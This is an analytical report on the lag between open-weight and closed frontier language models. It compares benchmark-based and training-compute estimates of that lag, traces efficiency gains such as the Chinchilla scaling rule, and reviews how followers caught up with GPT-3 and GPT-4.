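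The institutes also asked the models to exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, making the target run any program the attacker chooses, on 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The institutes did not estimate a lag in months from these results, which they call preliminary because the company's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

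A different kind of test gave a lag similar to the longer of these estimates. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on that benchmark had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag could mean a large difference in usefulness.

### Did each era halve the wait?

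In August 2026, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open-weight models caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before. Because each benchmark stops distinguishing the best models after a while, the report uses a new set of tests for each era instead of fitting one scale to all the models.

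The researchers ran most of the tests themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. They ran the open-weight models on the software and hardware in use when the models were released. They set the era's best result on each benchmark to 100, and a model's composite score is the average of its scaled results.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
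| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17 months, counted from March 2023 |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

How much the lag shrank depends heavily on which closed model it is measured from. Claude Opus 4.5 marks the start of the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, because most experts regard it as the first reliable model of that kind. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on the chosen tests. No open-weight model beat GPT-5.2 until GLM-5.2, six months later. The lag fell by about 30% from the reasoning era when measured from GPT-5.2, compared with nearly half when measured from Claude Opus 4.5.

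The lag in the first era also depends on which closed model is the target. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not the best closed model for most of that time, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If the target is GPT-4o, the last frontier model of the era, the lag is about seven months, from May 2024 to the release of DeepSeek-V3 that December. That is shorter than the reasoning era's 8.5 months, so the lag no longer halves between the two eras.

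The rule for deciding what counts as a match matters as much. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as matching GPT-4o, although it scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points below the target in January 2025, so for the reasoning era they counted the match from the updated version released in May. Ihle measures the lag separately for each threshold on each benchmark, and so finds that the original R1 caught up with o1-preview on several of them after 4.3 months. If the reasoning era's lag were 4.3 months, the sequence would be 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, with no decline after the first drop.

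The first wait may also be overestimated. Llama 3.1-405B scored 86, about ten points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so a weaker model could have passed the target earlier. If Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, had already passed it, the wait was between 13 and 14 months.

Part of the speed-up may reflect more frequent model releases. Cloutier and colleagues found that the leaders released a new model every 213 days in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. The three waits in the table therefore equal about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 release intervals. Followers caught up with a given model in fewer months, but by then the leaders had released about as many successors as in earlier eras. This would also explain how the wait for an era's first model could shrink while the distance to the latest model did not.

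Agentic-era tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on the composite score, which would mean the lag had vanished by August 2026, but Epoch AI's index put Kimi K3 about five points behind. The analysts themselves still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it and largely because they consider benchmarks an imperfect substitute for real tasks. They note that developers can easily raise their scores on public tests by training on imitations of those tests.

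### Sixteen months or 71 days

One of the longest estimates comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, which TIME reported on in November 2024. The researchers examined hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and found that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. They compared results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and also looked at training compute. Their main recent example was Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4.

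Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind. Both figures are correct, because they refer to different closed models. Epoch AI counted how long an open-weight model took to reach the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. Raschka started from Llama's score and looked for the first closed model that was at least as good. Llama came out 71 days after GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. On the index Raschka uses, Llama had therefore passed the original GPT-4 and reached the level of a much newer model.

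| Closed model used for comparison | Release | Lag of Llama 3.1-405B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | About 17 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 16 months | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.3 months | Raschka |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.1 months | Epoch AI's September 2026 data |

The two figures differed so much because the leading models had improved slowly after GPT-4. Sixteen months is the better measure of how long a dangerous ability would stay out of freely downloadable models. For a customer, the 71 days measure how old a closed model of similar quality was on the day Llama appeared.

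At least part of the fall in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, from a year in 2024 to three months in 2025, therefore comes from a change of method, so the two figures don't show that the lag itself collapsed. The 2025 estimate starts in January 2023 and covers nearly two years that the older study also examined, yet it averages only 3.5 months. By its measure, DeepSeek-V2 caught up to GPT-4 in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1-405B.

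### A forecast of zero lag

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) bases its forecast on a single index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as it stood in June 2026. The lag of open-weight models on that index had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the forecast seriously, and repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. He averaged the lag across all the measures for each month, and the average stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately. Interconnects also judged the lag to be steady, at about six months. It called even this surprising,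 since the leading American companies have far more computing power and data and might have been expected to pull away.

The single index was a poor basis for a forecast because the long lags at the start of its decline were probably artefacts. Extending the decline in a straight line would also take the lag below zero and soon put open-weight models months ahead of closed ones.

The index changed before the forecast date. In late April, the best open-weight models scored 54, six points below GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and gave more weight to held-out questions to stop developers from gaming the index. Version 5 followed in October, and the best open-weight model at the time scored 32 on it, 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Claude Haiku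 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

On 4 November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 46. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when Raschka counted it as 93 days behind on the separate Progress Index.

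## The lag in training compute

Open-weight developers are much further behind in training compute than in benchmark scores. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier, but at its release in January 2026 the model was less than six months behind the frontier on the ECI. Followers evidently get more capability from each unit of compute than the leaders did a few years before. Published recipes could explain this, but so could several other factors. Many of the compute figures are also rough.

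### How researchers estimate training compute

When a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, anyone can estimate its training compute by multiplying the two numbers and then multiplying by six. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

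The other direct method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the usual utilisation for large training runs. The two methods can disagree even for a well-documented model. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from parameters and tokens and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from Meta's 6.4 million chip-hours, and recorded a figure in between. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips ran at only about 23% utilisation, because the model's experts sit on different chips that must constantly exchange data. Assuming 40% would have overestimated the compute by about 70%.

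The inputs to compute estimates for closed models are often guesses. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, based on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. For Mistral Large, a closed model from the French company Mistral, Epoch took a newspaper report that training had cost less than 20 million euros and divided that figure by the price of renting chips.

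If there are no such reports, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then finds the point on the curve that matches the closed model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o comes from this method. These estimates can't be used to measure a closed model's efficiency, because Epoch AI produces them by assuming that the model was about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve.

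Epoch AI labels its estimates by precision. With 90% probability, a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative, so the 90% range is about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The bottom of that range is below the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

### Leaders and followers in pairs

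The table pairs leading models with followers that reached roughly the same level. OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Kimi K2.5 trailed GPT-5 by no more than two points on the ECI.

| Leader | Compute, FLOP | Follower | Compute, FLOP | Months later | Follower's compute relative to leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 24 | 1.4 times |
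| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 21 | About a sixth |
| o1 (preview) | 4 × 10²⁵, a guess | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | About a tenth |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 | About a eleventh |

Until the summer of 2024, open-weight models trailed by about as long in training compute as in capability. Llama 3.1-405B, the first open-weight model that Epoch AI rates above GPT-4 in training compute, came out 16 months after GPT-4. In the Epoch AI study that TIME reported on, the lag in matching GPT-4's capabilities was also about 16 months, again with Llama 3.1-405B. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, came close to GPT-4's compute a month earlier and may have exceeded it, since GPT-4's figure is uncertain.

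The two lags then diverged. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10²⁴ and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 4.9 × 10²⁴. All three came out in the second half of 2025 and used less compute than GPT-4. The compute lag from GPT-4 to Kimi K2.5 is at least 34 months. The elevenfold difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 gives another estimate of about 20 months, because the compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

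These figures differ so much partly because compute at the frontier does not grow steadily. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its early-2025 predecessor, GPT-4.5. The company had focused on post-training, the stages after the main training run on text (pre-training), and applied it to a smaller model. Models trained with more compute are not always better, either. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which scored higher a month later. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho finds that the gap in training compute has grown for both open-weight and Chinese models, though not dramatically.

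### Where DeepSeek-R1's tenfold saving came from

The comparison between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 appears to show the largest saving in training compute, but it is also the least certain. The o1 figure is the estimate for GPT-4o, reused on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on that model and used relatively little compute for the additional training. The GPT-4o estimate was itself inferred from benchmark scores.

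Most of DeepSeek-R1's training compute likewise went into pre-training DeepSeek-V3. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the first round of reinforcement learning had added 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many answers the model generated at each step, so Epoch AI used 65,536, a figure from the company's earlier work. The revised R1 paper reports 512. If the average answer length was the same, the round would have taken about a hundredth of the estimated compute.

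So the tenfold difference is between the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o and that used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The o1 announcement probably did not help DeepSeek achieve this reduction, because it contained nothing about pre-training. It may have helped DeepSeek add reasoning to a model it already had, but that step took much less compute than pre-training.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary rate of progress

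GPT-4 is a better starting point for measuring what DeepSeek saved, because its estimate doesn't depend on benchmark scores. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21.4 months after GPT-4 and was clearly stronger. On the composite score of Cloutier and colleagues, it was nearly level with GPT-4o. Since GPT-4 had used 6.4 times as much compute, the gain in efficiency per year was at least

6.4^(12/21.4) ≈ 2.8 times.

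This figure is a minimum because GPT-4's developers would have needed even more compute to match DeepSeek-V3 with 2023 methods. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute alone gives the figure a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.3.

The choice of the older model matters even more. Llama 3.1-405B was only five months older than DeepSeek-V3, but it used 11.5 times as much compute and scored lower on the same composite. That gap would imply a more than 300-fold gain in compute efficiency per year, so Meta's model was probably inefficient for its date.

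Researchers have tried to measure how fast efficiency improves in general, usually by estimating how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho collects estimates from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, from Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), and from two studies Ho worked on.

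| Estimate | Training covered | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

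*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes another Epoch AI figure, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, the same as the minimum rate for DeepSeek-V3. A developer improving at this ordinary rate would therefore have matched DeepSeek's reduction in compute over GPT-4 without learning anything unusual from any one paper.

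Scher's higher figure is meant specifically for followers. For each level on an Artificial Analysis index, Scher fitted a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. Followers may improve faster than the frontier because they know the level is attainable and can train on stronger models' outputs. The individual lines are erratic, though, with gains ranging from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. One commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

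Ordinary progress explains the most recent pair, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, less well. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to make up the difference if progress were 2.8 times a year, or 12 months at Ho's rate of 10 times a year. Kimi K2.5 nearly caught up with GPT-5 in six months. Either followers improve much faster than the general rate, GPT-5 used less compute than Epoch AI estimates, or Moonshot had help from stronger models' outputs. The estimated range for GPT-5's compute is wide enough that lower compute alone could explain the short lag.

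### Tracing a saving to a paper

A saving in training compute has too many possible sources to credit to one publication. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Some were DeepSeek's own, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. The company introduced it with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024, and Epoch AI concludes that DeepSeek developed most of the ingredients of R1 gradually during that year. Better training data may matter more than any of these inventions, and Ho suspects that it accounts for much of the progress that researchers had attributed to algorithms.

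Chinchilla is the published scaling result most likely to explain a large share of the savings in compute. Ho cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared an older type of network with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the gain in efficiency came from the Transformer itself and from Chinchilla's rule for dividing the compute budget, and both gains grew with scale. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. OpenAI also cited the Chinchilla paper in its GPT-4 report, which suggests it had already applied the rule. If so, the rule doesn't help explain why DeepSeek-V3 needed less compute than GPT-4.

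To narrow the gap by saving compute, a follower also has to be more efficient than the leaders are now, not just more efficient than an old model. DeepSeek-V3 was far more efficient than GPT-4, but in January 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American laboratories. The leaders had presumably saved compute too, and used it for better models.

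Ho doubts that copying innovations could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders can copy followers too. Even if a follower understands an innovation immediately, a new training run takes perhaps three months, and the leaders make further progress in the meantime. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

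### Dividing performance between compute and technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted the equation

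ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the score and C the training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Dividing any other term by β shows how much extra compute it is worth.

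Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer 14%. Shared progress explains less than either, and 47% is specific to the individual model. Between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024), shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.4 times a year, close to the lower estimates of ordinary progress. But the whole gain had arrived by the middle period.

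Nvidia has the largest estimated developer advantage, equivalent to 61 times the compute of a typical small developer. Microsoft, whose small Phi models learned largely from synthetic data, is just behind. DeepSeek's advantage is only 2.3 times and OpenAI's is about 10 times, but both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th, after adjusting for compute and date. DeepSeek-V3's sixfold reduction in compute relative to GPT-4 is well within that range, so one efficient model is weak evidence that its developer had learned something new.

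Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2-70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last, and find that the growth in compute more than accounts for the improvement. This result depends heavily on a figure of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, a rough estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI had estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ from benchmark scores, about 60 times less. With that figure and the same β, compute would account for about 60% of the improvement. Epoch AI's figure may well be too low, since it is below the later estimate for GPT-5, which supposedly used less compute than GPT-4.5. When Mertens and colleagues excluded all models with LifeArchitect.ai estimates, compute was still the main driver of frontier performance.

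Technique mattered much more below the frontier than at it. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to that drop. Mertens and colleagues expect developers without large amounts of compute to fall behind at the frontier. Open-weight developers have so far stayed within several months of the frontier on the ECI with perhaps a tenth of the compute. But most of their recent models are reasoning models, which the researchers excluded because they had no data on how much compute such models use while reasoning.

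## How followers responded to GPT-3, Chinchilla and GPT-4

Judging by public releases, followers took longer to match GPT-3 than GPT-4, even though OpenAI published most of GPT-3's recipe in 2020 and withheld nearly all of GPT-4's in 2023. This suggests that a lack of recipes was not their main obstacle. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper came out between the two models. Followers first adopted its advice, then trained on far more data than it recommended for a model's size.

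### Who caught up with GPT-3, and when

The most detailed evidence on GPT-3 comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), which examined nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, PanGu-alpha (from Huawei and Chinese research institutes) and GPT-NeoX-20B (from the independent research collective EleutherAI), were clearly weaker.

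Cottier counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 if it used the same architecture, was trained from scratch and came within 2% of GPT-3's performance. Only Meta and EleutherAI clearly set out to replicate GPT-3. The other developers changed the method a little, aiming for something better or at least different enough to publish.

| Model | Developer | Training finished (estimate) | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 | Weights |
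|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 | | Private |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better | Private |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar | Private |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | Better | Private |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar, but disputed | For approved researchers |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar | For anyone |

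DeepMind had a better model seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it secret for another year. The first rival that customers could use was probably Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which the Israeli startup AI21 Labs offered as a service about 14 months after the paper. The Korean company Naver announced a large model, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021, but Cottier is only 50% confident that it matched GPT-3.

The seven-month lag also depends on counting from the publication of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 about seven months before that, so DeepMind was about 14 months behind when measured from the end of one training run to the end of the other.

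The first open model to match GPT-3 took 23 months to appear, if OPT-175B counts as a match. It averaged about 2% below GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's standard for a successful replication. Readers objected that it was much worse in practice, and Cottier replied that he would probably no longer call it one. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was indisputably better than GPT-3.

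### What held followers back

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle for followers and expertise in training large models as the second. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, and experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. In an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. EleutherAI got its chips free from the cloud company CoreWeave but never had enough to train a model of GPT-3's size.

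Costs then fell quickly. The final training run for OPT-175B cost only about $1.7 million, mainly because Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used. Cottier estimates that a team still needed at least two years of combined experience working on models with billions of parameters.

This ranking doesn't fit the richest followers. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but Cottier concludes that they had not realized such models would be useful and would improve predictably with scale. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models and passed GPT-3 in seven months. Google had been paying less attention and took about 18 months.

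Meta may belong with them. Its OPT project lasted only 78 days and produced a trained model in January 2022, so it must have begun about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. A company of Meta's size would hardly have waited that long for lack of a few million dollars. More likely, replicating GPT-3 was not a priority.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped followers, ahead of donated compute and then open-source training software. French research agencies, for example, provided about €3 million for training BLOOM, and several developers used Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software to spread training over many chips.

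Most of GPT-3's publicity came from OpenAI's product rather than its paper. OpenAI had written the paper to avoid hype, and for six weeks after its publication, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of the code GPT-3 could write.

Knowing the details of OpenAI's method saved followers much less time. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's settings saves someone replicating it about 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own, which saved between two weeks and a month by his central estimates. OpenAI's decision not to publish its training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. These amounts are small compared with a wait of 23 months. Followers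 probably gained more from learning that scaling worked than from learning exactly how OpenAI had done it.

### How much sooner followers moved

Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He began by estimating how much later people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3 to arrive. The longer that delay, the less likely it is that a rival was about to build one anyway.

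| Evidence | Expected delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in the training compute of earlier models | 25 months | 30% |
| A trend in language models' compute, allowing for a model ten times above it | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's view that GPT-3 pushed other laboratories into scaling about a year early | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

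Cottier chose the weights by judgement, and they greatly affect the final average because the inputs range from two months to more than two years. The 25 months in the first row is a weighted average of five forecasts, which range from 9 to 75 months. Without the 75-month forecast, the final average would be about nine months instead of 11.

Cottier then lowered the 11-month estimate to six months without a calculation. He did so partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and partly because the compute trends didn't fully reflect the leading developers' growing interest in language models since 2018. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time.

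There is some direct evidence that GPT-3 influenced other developers. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up its models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after the GPT-3 paper, although a capable team could have built one in less time, so most of the later projects probably began after their developers had seen GPT-3. But Cottier got direct information from the developers of only three of the nine models, and he says many of his conclusions rest on intuition and argument rather than hard evidence.

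The six-month estimate covers knowledge of GPT-3 from any source. Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from the effects of the excitement in July 2020 and of what people at rival laboratories had heard privately. The paper alone might account for most of the six months or almost none. Cottier also estimates that another developer would have needed six months to discover GPT-3's abilities, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI had published neither paper. This applies the same estimate to a second question, so it doesn't confirm the answer to the first.

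OpenAI learned nothing from its own announcement, so any time the announcement saved its rivals shortened their lag in reaching GPT-3's level by the same amount. If the central estimate is right, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in about June 2021 without the announcement, instead of December 2020. The laboratories also slowed each other down by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier.

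### What followers did with Chinchilla's rule

The Chinchilla paper of March 2022 helped with the obstacle Cottier ranks first, because developers could train a better model with the same compute by following its rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

Cottier estimated the saving with the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their training runs,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

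which for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion tokens (D) comes to about 2.00. The penalty for limited data is 0.25 and the penalty for limited size only 0.06, so OpenAI had made the model far too big for the amount of data. Cottier looked for the cheapest model with the same loss and found one with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

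This threefold saving is rough, because two models with the same loss can differ in their skills and *Chinchilla Scaling* disputes the precision of the fitted formula. The cheapest model in Cottier's calculation also has 78 tokens per parameter rather than 20. At 20, the same formula gives a model with about 32 billion parameters and a saving of 2.6 times. AlexaTM 20B, a real model with roughly the size and amount of data that Cottier calculated, offers some support, since it beat GPT-3 on two language benchmarks.

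Meta applied the new advice within a year. In February 2023 it released the LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly the recommended ratio. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute. This was a slightly larger reduction than Cottier had calculated, though better data and other improvements probably contributed. Meta trained its smallest LLaMA model on far more tokens per parameter than recommended, and other developers later took this much further.

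| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 (paper only) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA, largest | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| LLaMA, smallest | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
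| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | About 37 trillion, inferred from compute | Over 4,000 |

In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had 20 times the recommended ratio. At that growth rate, a 20-fold increase takes a little over two and a half years, so open-weight models would have passed the recommended ratio around the end of 2022.

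Part of this growth comes from counting only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 training tokens for each parameter it uses on a given token, but only 22 for each of its 671 billion total parameters. The Chinchilla rule comes from experiments with models that use all their parameters for every token, and it's unclear which count applies to a mixture of experts. But small models such as Qwen3-8B also use all their parameters, and they exceed the rule by far more than DeepSeek-V3 does.

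Developers trained on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends to get smaller models, which are cheaper to fine-tune and faster to run, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) points out. The Chinchilla formula implies that a smaller model can reach the same loss with little extra training compute. At 400 tokens per parameter, a model needs only 7.3 billion parameters to match GPT-3's loss. Training it takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 6% more than training the 32-billion-parameter model that follows the rule.

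The smaller model then takes less than a quarter as much compute to run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the savings offset the extra training compute after some 150 billion tokens, half the size of GPT-3's training set, and a popular model can easily process that many. The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers had fitted the formula to training runs of at most 500 billion tokens and the smaller model would need to train on nearly 3 trillion.

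Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to keep them small, since many users run them on their own machines. In another August 2025 study, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

The Chinchilla paper offered leaders and followers alike a threefold saving, worth about a year of ordinary progress in efficiency. This made GPT-3's level cheaper to reach for developers that had not yet reached it. Cottier expected about 20 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, compared with roughly ten in the two years before. At the frontier, OpenAI could use the same saving to build a better model, so there is little reason to think the paper shortened the lag there.

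### GPT-4's year at the top

In late 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the leading laboratories would publish less in future. OpenAI did so a few months later in its GPT-4 report.

GPT-4 then had the highest ECI of any model for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by o1, and the median for the 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks. Epoch's public index doesn't score models from before 2023, so GPT-3 may have had a longer lead than GPT-4.

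These figures are for single models, and a company can end its own model's lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, but the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only significant differences would make several of the later leads moderately longer.

Secrecy is an obvious explanation for GPT-4's long lead, but it fits the other cases badly. OpenAI was secretive about o1 too, yet o1 led for only 98 days. GPT-3, with its mostly public recipe, is the reverse case:

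| Time until | After GPT-3 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company released a model at least as good | About 14 months (Jurassic-1-Jumbo) | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) |
| An open-weight model roughly matched it | 23 months (OPT-175B, disputed) | 14 months (DeepSeek-V2) or 16 months (Llama 3.1-405B) |

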